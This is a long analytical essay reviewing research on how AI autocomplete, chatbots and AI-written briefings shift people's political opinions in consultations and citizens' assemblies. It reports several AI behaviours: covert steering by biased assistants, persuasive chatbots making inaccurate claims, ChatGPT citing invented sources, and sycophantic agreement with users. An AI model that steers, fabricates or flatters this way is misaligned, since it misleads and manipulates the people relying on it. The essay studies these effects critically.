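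A warning about mistakes also does little to protect people from arguments that contain no mistakes. The claim that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment is a serious argument against it, and a writer who checks that argument for errors may well find it sound. To correct for the bias, she would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out while it kept suggesting more for the same side. A clinician can ignore a bad recommendation, but refusing the suggestions did not protect the writers.

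Persuading people to use less AI text may not stop them from absorbing the AI's opinions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some Indian and American participants a chart of an AI's supposed values, such as how important it considered religion and family. When people saw the chart before doing anything else related to values, the AI's share of their essays fell from 36% to 24%. Two other versions, in which participants first answered questions about their own values, had no statistically reliable effect. The study had only 149 participants, and the researchers treated each person's two essays as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also measured only what people wrote, on subjects such as favorite foods and holidays, and not whether their opinions changed.

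Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This approach fits the account of reactive writing, since he finishes searching his memory before any suggestion can interrupt him, but none of these experiments tested it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. Röttger and colleagues tried pop-ups that warned writers about distorted text, and the results give little reason for optimism.

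### Ordinary assistants and lasting effects

The assistants in the autocomplete experiments were designed to favor one side. Jakesch and colleagues found that a hidden instruction at the start was not enough to keep the model on that side when writers argued strongly for the other, so they inserted another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. This suggests that ordinary autocomplete would often reinforce the position a writer has already taken, which might make people more certain without moving them all in the same direction. The model's own leanings probably matter more for undecided writers, who give it no position to follow.

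Ordinary assistants can change the position a text takes. Abdulhai and colleagues collected essays on money and happiness, and those written with heavy reliance on a chatbot were more often neutral. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, some of those writers may have become more neutral themselves, but judging the essays cannot show whether they did.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) tested a more open form of influence. The researchers told participants the general scenario, then had them spend six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from GPT-4.1-mini. One experiment, with 1,007 people, used a scenario in which cuts to training grants caused a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. Another, with 894 people, used a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the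 tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing about the cyberattack raised support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, which would put the average participant at about the 75th percentile of the comparison group. The effect on support for science funding was only 0.10 standard deviations and could be due to chance, though it was 0.21 among people who said they knew little about the issue. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, so people probably had firmer opinions on it. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly because they measured attitudes with different questions.

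If unfamiliarity does make people easier to sway, members of minipublics are more exposed than most, because organizers often ask them to judge issues they have never thought about. But familiarity doesn't fully protect people, since biased autocomplete also shifted opinions on subjects such as the death penalty. In the story-writing experiments too, the amount of AI text that participants accepted was unrelated to their attitudes. The scenarios were deliberately alarming, so the results don't show what happens when someone uses an ordinary assistant to write about a subject they chose.

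No one yet knows how long such changes last. All of these experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, and the earlier survey in the second 2026 experiment recorded only participants' starting views. There is a hint of persistence in the medical task, where errors among unwarned participants in the third experiment fell from 35% to 24% once the AI was off, but remained well above the 6% error rate among people who had never used it. This result covers only a few minutes of a task with right answers. Repeated use could strengthen the effect on opinions, or people could drift back to their earlier views within days.

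Even a short-lived effect would matter in some forms of public input. A resident who sends her comment as soon as she finishes it is giving her view at that moment, even if she would think differently a week later. A citizens' assembly that meets over several months gives a temporary shift time to fade, as long as members don't go back to the same assistant before each meeting.

The studies also used models several generations behind current systems. Bhat and colleagues' assistant was based on GPT-3, and the 2026 autocomplete experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of Bhat's interviewees accepted suggestions because they admired the prose, and one took the polished style as a sign of expertise. More polished suggestions from newer models could therefore influence writers more. But newer models may also be better at following the writer's own position.

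### Whether unnoticed influence makes a view less one's own

Most of the writers in the autocomplete experiments were in the same position as Helen, the panel member who took up autocompleted reasons without noticing. They would probably pass Frankfurt's endorsement test, but Christman's historical test depends on how they would react to learning how their view arose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias afterwards, and on average their opinions stayed where the assistant had moved them. These participants may have thought the arguments were good and decided to keep the view regardless of where it came from, in which case it is their own. Or they may have thought the warning didn't apply to them. Most writers denied that the assistant had influenced them, and someone who believes that has no reason to reconsider. To apply Christman's test, participants would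 have needed to know how their own views had changed, but the researchers told them only about the assistant.

Writers would have trouble noticing that an assistant had changed their view. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked writers what they had thought of social media before the discussion. Even these recollections differed by about 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant the writers had used. Some writers apparently remembered already holding a view they had just acquired. Writers also lose track of which words are theirs. According to *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), inline suggestions make this worse because they go straight into the document, where they look like the rest of the text.

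Writers who never notice the slant of an autocomplete tool cannot question its influence on them. Participants in the story-writing experiments were better able to do so, because they knew the scenario in advance and many could say what had affected them. One wrote that the story "made me realize how big a threat this is to my everyday life." That person can ask whether a story about a single imagined day is a good reason to support more spending on satellites, and change their mind if it isn't.

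The second 2026 experiment had most of what a proper historical test requires, because the researchers knew each participant's earlier opinion. They could have told a writer that her answer on fracking had moved from 2 to 4 in a few weeks, shown her the suggestions she had seen, and asked which answer she wanted to keep. If she went back to 2, the new view was probably not her own in Christman's sense, but if she kept 4 and could say why, she had probably been persuaded.

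Even this would not show that the assistant changed her mind, since people often answer the same question differently a few weeks apart. The experiments detect the assistant's influence only by comparing group averages, so they cannot show which writers' answers it changed.

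## Learning about an issue from chatbots and AI briefing materials

People who ask a chatbot about an issue usually want to learn about it, and some of them will change their minds. Public bodies want this too. If nobody's opinion changed in a deliberative poll, an ordinary survey would have produced the same results. A change of opinion is therefore less suspicious here than it was among the writers with biased autocomplete, who set out to express one opinion and ended up with another. Whether the change counts as learning or steering depends on how the chatbot caused it.

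### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A source informs people when it gives them true, relevant information they can use to reach their own conclusion. It persuades them when it openly offers reasons for a particular conclusion. It manipulates them when it changes their view by deceiving them or by getting around their judgment, for instance by making them feel guilty.

From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, will have to work, study or do community service to keep their coverage. Suppose a member of a citizens' panel opposes this rule because she thinks it will cut off new mothers. A chatbot tells her, correctly, that the rule exempts people who are pregnant or have recently given birth, and she drops her opposition. The chatbot has informed her, even though it reversed her view. If it then argues that people who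 receive public help should give something back, it is persuading her, and she can see which side it is on and respond. If a campaign set up the chatbot to win support and it falsely tells her that nobody can lose coverage over missing paperwork, it is manipulating her.

If the chatbot makes the same false claim by accident, most people wouldn't call it manipulation, but her support is as defective as Helen's was when her source misinformed her. Another hard case is a list of true facts that all favor one side. The chatbot is persuading her if it presents the list as the case for the rule, but it misleads her about what she is reading if it calls the list a neutral summary.

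Chatbots can inform people about political issues. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people who researched political topics with a chatbot came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who searched the web themselves. In *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a chatbot taught people where the parties stood without changing what they thought of the parties. That chatbot seems to have informed people without steering them, but unchanged opinions are not a good general test of this, because some people should change their minds when they learn something new.

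### Ordinary chatbots compared with deliberative polls

Knowledge tests require questions with a right answer, which most policy choices don't have. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose to judge a chatbot's influence by whether it moves opinions the way deliberative polls do. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Half the topics came from the US part of Meta's community forum on chatbots. The rest came from a series called America in One Room and covered taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules.

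The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for their opinion on the proposals in one topic. Each participant then had a conversation with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1) and answered the same questions again. About three-quarters discussed their topic. The rest, a control group, talked about travel so that the researchers could rule out that merely using a chatbot changes people's opinions of chatbots. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the models in the policy conversations were instructed only to keep their name and maker secret. Participants received an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their views. Someone who instead asks for reasons to oppose a wealth tax would probably have a more one-sided conversation.

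Hewitt and colleagues compared each proposal's average change after the conversations with its average change in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and Meta's (p = 0.01). Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support, or lose less, after people discussed them with a chatbot. The correlation held within each party and among people with similar starting opinions, but there was no sign of it in the travel group.

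However, correlation is an incomplete measure of similarity. If a chatbot made people half a point more favorable to every proposal than the polls did, the correlation would be the same, because it depends only on which proposals gained more than others. It would also be the same if the chatbot moved everyone half as far as the polls did. A model that encourages people to agree with whatever is under discussion could therefore get a perfect score.

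On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on Meta's. These figures count movement in either direction, and they include changes that occur because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Only the change beyond the travel group's reflects the discussion. Hewitt and colleagues plot the travel group's change but don't give the number. They report that the policy conversations had a significantly larger effect and that only the people who had them changed substantially.

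Another experiment gives a rough estimate of this inconsistency. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants watched an unrelated video between two surveys, and their answers still moved by an average of 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to 0.4 points on Hewitt's scale. If participants in the two studies were equally inconsistent, noise could account for a sizable part of the 0.94 and a smaller part of the 1.30. About 44% of those who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views, which suggests that the rest of the movement was real.

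The conversations did not bring people closer together. The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, rose by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on Meta's, whereas the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The rise itself is less certain than the contrast with the polls, because the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but showed no measurable change after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, though they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the chatbot users, unlike the poll participants, did not meet members of the other party.

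All six models had about the same effect on participants' opinions, but participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How compelling people find a chatbot is apparently a poor guide to how much it changes their minds.

### Whether resemblance to a poll makes influence legitimate

Deliberative polls are an appealing standard because people who disagree about nuclear power may still agree on a fair way to discuss it, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions ought to move. But the benchmark compares only the results of the polls with those of chatbot conversations, and very different processes can lead to the same result. If support for new nuclear plants rises by a point after poll participants question an engineer and an opponent of the plants, a chatbot could produce the same rise by inventing a safety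 record. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models might move users in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, so they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

To use the polls as a standard, Kroner Dale and colleagues also assume that opinions changed mainly because of new information, reflection and discussion, and that another random sample of citizens would have moved in much the same way. Both are plausible but not certain, since a confident speaker can sway a small group for bad reasons. Experts also had to choose what went into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere". The benchmark covers only the United States, and they doubt that people in less liberal or individualistic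 traditions would accept the idea of good influence it uses.

A poll can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues on which the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Even on the issues they kept, a chatbot might draw on evidence that participants in 2021 could not have seen. If that evidence moved people in the opposite direction from the poll, the chatbot would score badly even though it had informed them better. The researchers therefore don't want developers to train models toward a perfect correlation. They regard a correlation near or below zero as a reason to investigate, especially if the divergence would benefit the model's maker. This concern applies to half of the 12 topics, which are about how companies should design chatbots.

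Used this way, the benchmark is a sensible warning sign. It provides much less support for the claim that influence is legitimate if it resembles a deliberative poll's. A panel member doesn't make a view her own by reaching the conclusion a poll's participants would have reached, just as a perfect forecast didn't authorize the town council to sell its park. In a poll, another participant can challenge an expert in front of her, but nobody else is there to notice if a chatbot misleads her in a private conversation.

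### A chatbot that asks questions

Li and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, tested a chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of answering them. They had 1,173 Americans read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: the Medicaid work requirement, police use of live facial recognition in public places, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to the chatbot, others reflected in writing on the same questions without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, with no AI present.

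The researchers instructed the chatbot to help people state the main reason for their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might think. They told it not to praise, criticize or try to moderate anyone's position. It could raise a competing consideration but not a series of objections. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested a web search.

An AI model scored the quality of each discussion on seven aspects, such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected unaided. Compared with the video, unaided reflection did not measurably improve the discussion, and it left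 people with slightly more extreme positions beforehand.

The chatbot's advantage over the video was larger, at 0.38 standard deviations, in the 303 groups whose members started on opposite sides. In the other 88 groups the advantage was close to zero, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that the chatbot helps only when members start on opposite sides.

The table shows how far participants' opinions of the policy moved, in either direction, on the scale from 1 to 7.

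| Preparation | Changed their answer before the discussion | Average movement before the discussion | Average movement from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Unaided reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The chatbot users reconsidered their views earlier, but by the end the other two groups had changed theirs just as much. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. The amount of change can't show that on its own, since two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The average direction of change also didn't differ between the three groups, which is better evidence. The study could still have missed a small effect on people's views of one of the policies.

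The improvement in quality warrants caution, partly because the researchers used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, as both chatbot and judge. If the chatbot encouraged people to argue in a style that the model rates highly, that would have raised their scores. Human raters agreed fairly well with the judge's total scores (a correlation of 0.70) but hardly at all on whether messages showed respect for social groups (0.05). More of the chatbot users also looked up outside information, so web searches may explain some of the improvement.

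A chatbot's questions can also steer people. This chatbot's instructions included asking how a policy would work in practice, a reasonable question that puts more pressure on people who propose a change than on those who want to keep things as they are. One participant supported the Medicaid requirement on principle but realized, when the chatbot asked how the process would work, that they didn't know. Still, a person in this position has supplied most of their own reasons. If they later learned how the chatbot worked, they would find little to object to in how they formed their view, so this use of AI does well on Christman's historical test. Li and colleagues stress that their results don't apply to ordinary chatbots, whose developers design them to answer questions.

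### Chatbots told to persuade

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion tested chatbots that were told which position to argue for. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward the assigned position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among those who started out disagreeing. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

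Hackenburg's 9.4 points and the 0.94 points on a ten-point scale in Hewitt's *DeliberationBench* measure different things. Hackenburg's figure is a net shift toward one side beyond what a control group showed. Hewitt's counts movement in any direction, including noise, so the net effect of an ordinary chatbot is smaller than 0.94 points. Bailey and Torres describe a smaller effect on choices between candidates in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). In a study of American voters, a chatbot trained to favor Kamala Harris moved likely Trump supporters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes.

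The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than one point. On average, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive configurations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. When a version of GPT-4o released in March 2025 was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

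The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to make more than 20 claims in nine minutes may start making false ones because it has run out of good ones.

Newer models have since been more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, against 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. A difference that large would show up in a public body's vote count. AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared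 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. An organizer worried about steering could therefore shorten a chatbot's answers, although the slower, briefer AI was still as persuasive as the best debaters.

Participants in these conversations could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Organizers often ask participants afterwards whether a session was informative, and these results suggest that their answers are a poor measure of whether they learned anything true.

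Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a minipublic usually votes within days or weeks after its members learn about the issue, and its decision can last much longer than the opinions behind it.

### Material that organizers supply

Organizers can choose the briefing materials they hand out, though they can't control what participants ask a chatbot at home. Mowbray's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes tests at the University of Bath in which an early version of ChatGPT wrote briefings suitable for a citizens' assembly, including one on assisted dying. The briefings were clear and covered a range of ethical and legal considerations, but they contained no case studies or personal testimony, which an assembly on assisted dying would surely want. A member who has read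 only about safeguards and legal tests may find it hard to respond to someone whose father took months to die.

ChatGPT also tended to agree with the stance of the question, and when Mowbray asked for a conspiratorial story about 15-minute cities, it wrote a plausible one. Mowbray says many of the sources it listed did not exist and gives the UK government's Net Zero Strategy as an example, but the government did publish a strategy of that name in October 2021. Invented sources are now easier to catch because current chatbots can search the web and link to the pages they cite, but the tendency to agree with the user is harder to detect.

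People don't always look for such faults. In *Questionable devices*, Waller, Moats and colleagues brought ChatGPT into eight workshops in London, Cardiff, Edinburgh and Belfast on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each group of about eight people agreed on a question for ChatGPT and assessed its answer at the end of the day. The researchers had hoped that the chatbot's oddities would lead people to question all the information they received, including the experts' material. This sometimes happened, but participants mostly treated ChatGPT as an ordinary source of information. They were using version 3.5, and today's more fluent models probably give people even less reason for doubt.

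A team at the University of Wuppertal tried to avoid some of these problems by restricting what the chatbot could draw on. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes what was apparently the first minipublic in Germany to use a purpose-built AI system. Its members considered how to encourage democratic participation in a medium-sized town in North Rhine-Westphalia. The team filled a database with the information that experts had given the members, who could ask the chatbot about it at any time while learning or deliberating. The researchers observed the process, surveyed members before, during and after it, and interviewed some of them to find out how they reacted to the chatbot and whether it added value.

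A chatbot built this way should be less likely to bring in unreviewed outside material, but it can still misstate what the experts said, and it keeps any slant in their material. Ash, Galletta and Opocher provide some evidence that the format can help. Before California's referendums in November 2024, they randomly assigned voters to use either the state's official voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the same guide. Voters with BallotBot gave better answers to in-depth questions about the measures and were less overconfident. Both groups had the same information available, so the improvement probably came from being able to ask questions. But voters can answer questions about a measure correctly without weighing it fairly, and unlike members of a minipublic, they don't have to explain their choice to anyone.

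### Framing and omission

A briefing can lead readers toward one conclusion without containing a false sentence. Li and colleagues' participants read a careful, factual text about Medicaid that gives no arguments for either side, but it still involves choices of wording. It calls the policy a "work mandate", while the title of the federal rule it cites refers to a "community engagement requirement". Both names fit, because people can satisfy the rule by working or volunteering, but the first draws attention to compulsion and the second to taking part in local life.

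The briefing mentions that people who lose coverage can reapply at any time, but omits how many are likely to lose it and how much it will cost to check everyone's hours. A supporter could complain that the briefing never explains why anyone wanted the rule. All of Li's participants read the same text, so these gaps cannot explain the differences between the groups, but they could affect the vote in a real minipublic.

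A briefing can mislead readers by omitting one fact, even if every sentence in it is true. The briefing on public broadcasting says that federal grants made up about 10.6% of public television's revenue in 2024, and that the share was substantially higher for rural and tribal stations. Without the second fact, a reader might well conclude that the stations could manage without the money. If 90 of 100 equal-sized stations got 6% of their revenue from the government and the other ten got 50%, the average would be 10.4%. Ending the grants might close those ten stations, even though it would cause only minor difficulty for the rest.

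A question can also frame the issue. One of the questions in Waller and colleagues' workshops was how feasible carbon removal is and over what timeframe. An expert or a chatbot could answer this technical-sounding question accurately and at length. But they would be assuming that carbon removal is worth pursuing, and they might never mention the objection that it gives polluters an excuse to keep emitting. Waller and colleagues draw on a long line of research into how supposedly technical questions hide political choices like this one.

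### Vetting for balance

Checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal what a briefing leaves out. Organizers of deliberative polls, including Meta's, therefore usually show drafts to an advisory committee with people from competing sides. An opponent of the Medicaid rule will notice that the draft has no estimate of how many people will lose coverage. But someone still has to choose the committee, and members who agree on what the two main positions are can all overlook a third. Balance is also a matter of judgment, because an argument that few experts accept may deserve less space than the opposing argument, or none.

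A committee can vet an AI-written booklet as it would any other, but a chatbot is harder to vet because it writes a new text for every question. If 100 members ask 20 questions each, the committee would have to read 2,000 answers, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes per answer. It could instead review the database and the chatbot's instructions in advance, put difficult questions to it from both sides, and check a sample of the answers while the panel is still meeting. Li and colleagues published their chatbot's instructions in full, so critics can see what it was supposed to do, but not what leanings the model picked up in training.

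Even if the committee has approved every passage in the database, a member sees only the ones the chatbot selects. A member who asks how the Medicaid rule will save money may get a correct answer about savings and never learn about the cost of enforcing it. If the chatbot also tends to agree with the stance of a question, as Mowbray found with ChatGPT, supporters and opponents could form different impressions of the rule from the same approved material. A booklet shows the unwelcome arguments to everyone who reads it. Organizers could have members read the booklet first and then ask the chatbot questions about it.

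## When many participants' views move toward the same model

Panel members can each learn something from a chatbot while their combined input becomes less informative to the public body consulting them. If 100 members put their questions to the same model, they may come away with the same few reasons, and the body may receive something closer to one answer repeated 100 times. This is homogenization, a reduction in the differences between people's views, reasons or wording. How much it matters depends on which of these has become more similar and on whether the body wants the input as evidence or as authorization.

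### Wording, reasons and conclusions

Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a library. If chatbots write all the letters in the same courteous style, the wording has converged, though residents may disagree as much as ever. If every letter discusses the heating bill and none mentions the children who do homework there, the reasons have converged, even if residents split evenly on what to do. If most residents end up mildly in favor of closing, their conclusions have converged. A shift in the mean is different from convergence, because every resident could become slightly more favorable to closing without any two of them coming closer together.

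| Change | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording converges | Similarity of embeddings, or counts of stylistic features | Letters on opposite sides can score as nearly alike |
| Reasons converge | Number of distinct arguments, or similarity of key points | How many people find each argument convincing |
| Conclusions converge | Fall in the standard deviation of ratings | People who trade places in equal numbers |
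| Mean shift | Change in the average rating | Whether people agree more than before |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. "Close the library" and "Don't close the library" would score as very similar because they share a subject, so a high score is weak evidence that two texts reach the same conclusion.

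Standard deviations can also miss changes of opinion. If ten supporters and ten opponents swap positions, the average and the spread stay the same although 20 people have changed their minds. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns. The term "polarization" is also ambiguous. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, use it for a group whose average moves toward the nearer end of the scale, while others use it for a widening gap between two camps.

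The kinds of convergence overlap in practice, because a tool that changes wording can also change a conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, found that a grammar edit reversed a student's argument.

### A simple model

Suppose participants rate a proposal from 0 to 10, then consult a language model whose answers favor position m. If x is a participant's starting view and w is the weight they give to the model, their new view is

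(1 − w)x + wm

Suppose the average starting view is 4, the standard deviation is 2.5, the model's position m is 7, and the weight w that participants give it is 0.2. Someone who starts at 2 moves to 3, and someone who starts at 9 moves to 8.6. The new average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6. The standard deviation is multiplied by 1 − w, so it falls to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. The model's position doesn't affect the spread, because wm adds the same amount to everyone's view.

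The average and the spread can each change without the other. If the model favored 4, which was already the group's average, the spread would still fall to 2.0 but the average would not change. If an argument instead raised everyone's rating by 0.6 points, the average would rise to 4.6 and the spread would remain 2.5.

A public body that only counts votes could hardly tell whether people's ratings had moved toward 7 or had all risen by 0.6 points. If ratings follow a bell curve and everyone with a rating above 5 votes yes, support starts at 34%. It rises to 42% in the first case and 44% in the second.

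Participants don't all give a model the same weight, and a model may not have a single position. Still, there is experimental evidence that participants' views can shift in the same direction without converging. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 Americans read real people's dilemmas, wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values. For one dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Compared with the readers, the chatbot users moved 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations toward personal interests and away from social ones. All three chatbots had this effect, but it had disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI.

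The chatbot users did not become detectably more alike in which values they put first, and their advice didn't converge either. This is surprising, because each chatbot gave different people very similar replies (an average cosine similarity of about 0.89, against 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages). Participants apparently took different ideas from those replies. But with only 50 people per group, the experiment could detect a change in the average more easily than a change in the spread, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. People did come to differ less in how strongly they favored some values over others, but only after the average had moved back.

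### AI assistance and the range of ideas

Much of the evidence on reasons comes from creative writing, where researchers can easily collect many answers to one prompt. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI, and others thought of their own and then had the AI suggest an explanation. Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When people supplied the ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, but the metaphors and explanations taken together were more alike.

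Dong and Yakura conclude that this kind of help standardizes how people express ideas but not the ideas themselves. This conclusion may be too generous, since an explanation contains reasons as well as wording. The nearest equivalent in a consultation is Helen's form, on which she chose "yes" herself but submitted a paragraph she never read. A thousand such forms could preserve the full range of participants' conclusions even if all the reasons came from one source.

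Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. With AI-supplied ideas, this difference was no longer detectable, though it may have shrunk by chance. A council that seeks out immigrants partly because they may notice things other residents don't could lose some of that benefit if everyone starts from a chatbot's suggestions. Individual participants have little reason to prevent this. In the experiment, independent raters judged metaphors more creative when AI had supplied the idea, even though the metaphors as a group became less varied.

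The stage at which people contribute also affects how varied the results are. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Chains made up only of AI systems produced less varied stories than chains of people. Replacing the AI planner with a person made the stories more varied, and they remained so through all the later AI stages. A person who wrote or reviewed in the middle of the chain made much less difference.

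Results for wholly AI-written text may not apply to people who use AI for part of a task. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews compare only AI-written text with human-written text. It also describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users individually had more ideas than other participants, but their ideas as a group were more alike, apparently because the model proposed similar ideas to different people.

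Using more than one assistant might help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analyzed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, taking about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some with either Claude or ChatGPT, and the rest with both in different roles. For argumentative essays, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. An AI model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured the average cosine similarity between points from essays on the same prompt.

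| Assistance | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One general assistant | 0.748 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 |

The increase in similarity with one assistant is probably real (p = 0.033) but small, and a difference of 0.013 in cosine similarity has no obvious practical meaning. It would be more useful for a council to know how many arguments had disappeared. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Even if it is real, one model with two sets of instructions might work just as well, because Kumar and colleagues changed the number of assistants and their roles together. The people with one assistant were divided between Claude and ChatGPT, yet their points still became more alike, so it may not be enough for participants to choose different companies' chatbots. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or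 confused more often.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

AI can also widen a discussion if designed to do so. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments at the University of Zurich in which groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, and a bot posted a missing argument, beginning "Have you considered".

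In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups mentioned 14.7 distinct arguments on average without the bot and 16.2 with it. The second, with 2,611 people, tested whether knowing that the bot was an AI mattered. Groups without the bot mentioned 15.4 arguments, those with an "AI Moderator" 16.6, and those with a "Moderator" 17.4. The difference between the two moderator groups could be due to chance. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant in the second experiment, it did not reliably increase the number of arguments each person made, with or without the AI label.

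Since the bot offered three arguments per discussion, a gain of one or two could mean that groups simply picked up some of its suggestions. Those suggestions would still help a group that had overlooked them. But every group's suggestions came from the same list. A public body that used such a bot in 200 groups might hear more arguments in each discussion while the discussions became more alike, and it would still miss anything the 66 experts had missed.

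Participants in the second experiment also rated discussions with the AI moderator as less representative than discussions without a bot, by 0.19 standard deviations. Vuk and colleagues had expected the opposite. The unlabeled moderator had almost the same effect, so distrust of AI doesn't explain the lower ratings. Perhaps the reminders of missing arguments made people notice how narrow their group was. The finding matters to organizers who want participants to accept a discussion's outcome.

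### Assistants that agree with everyone

The simple model gives every participant the same m, but chatbots often adapt their position to the user. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or asks if they are getting shorter. This tendency, called sycophancy, arises partly because developers train chatbots on human feedback. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

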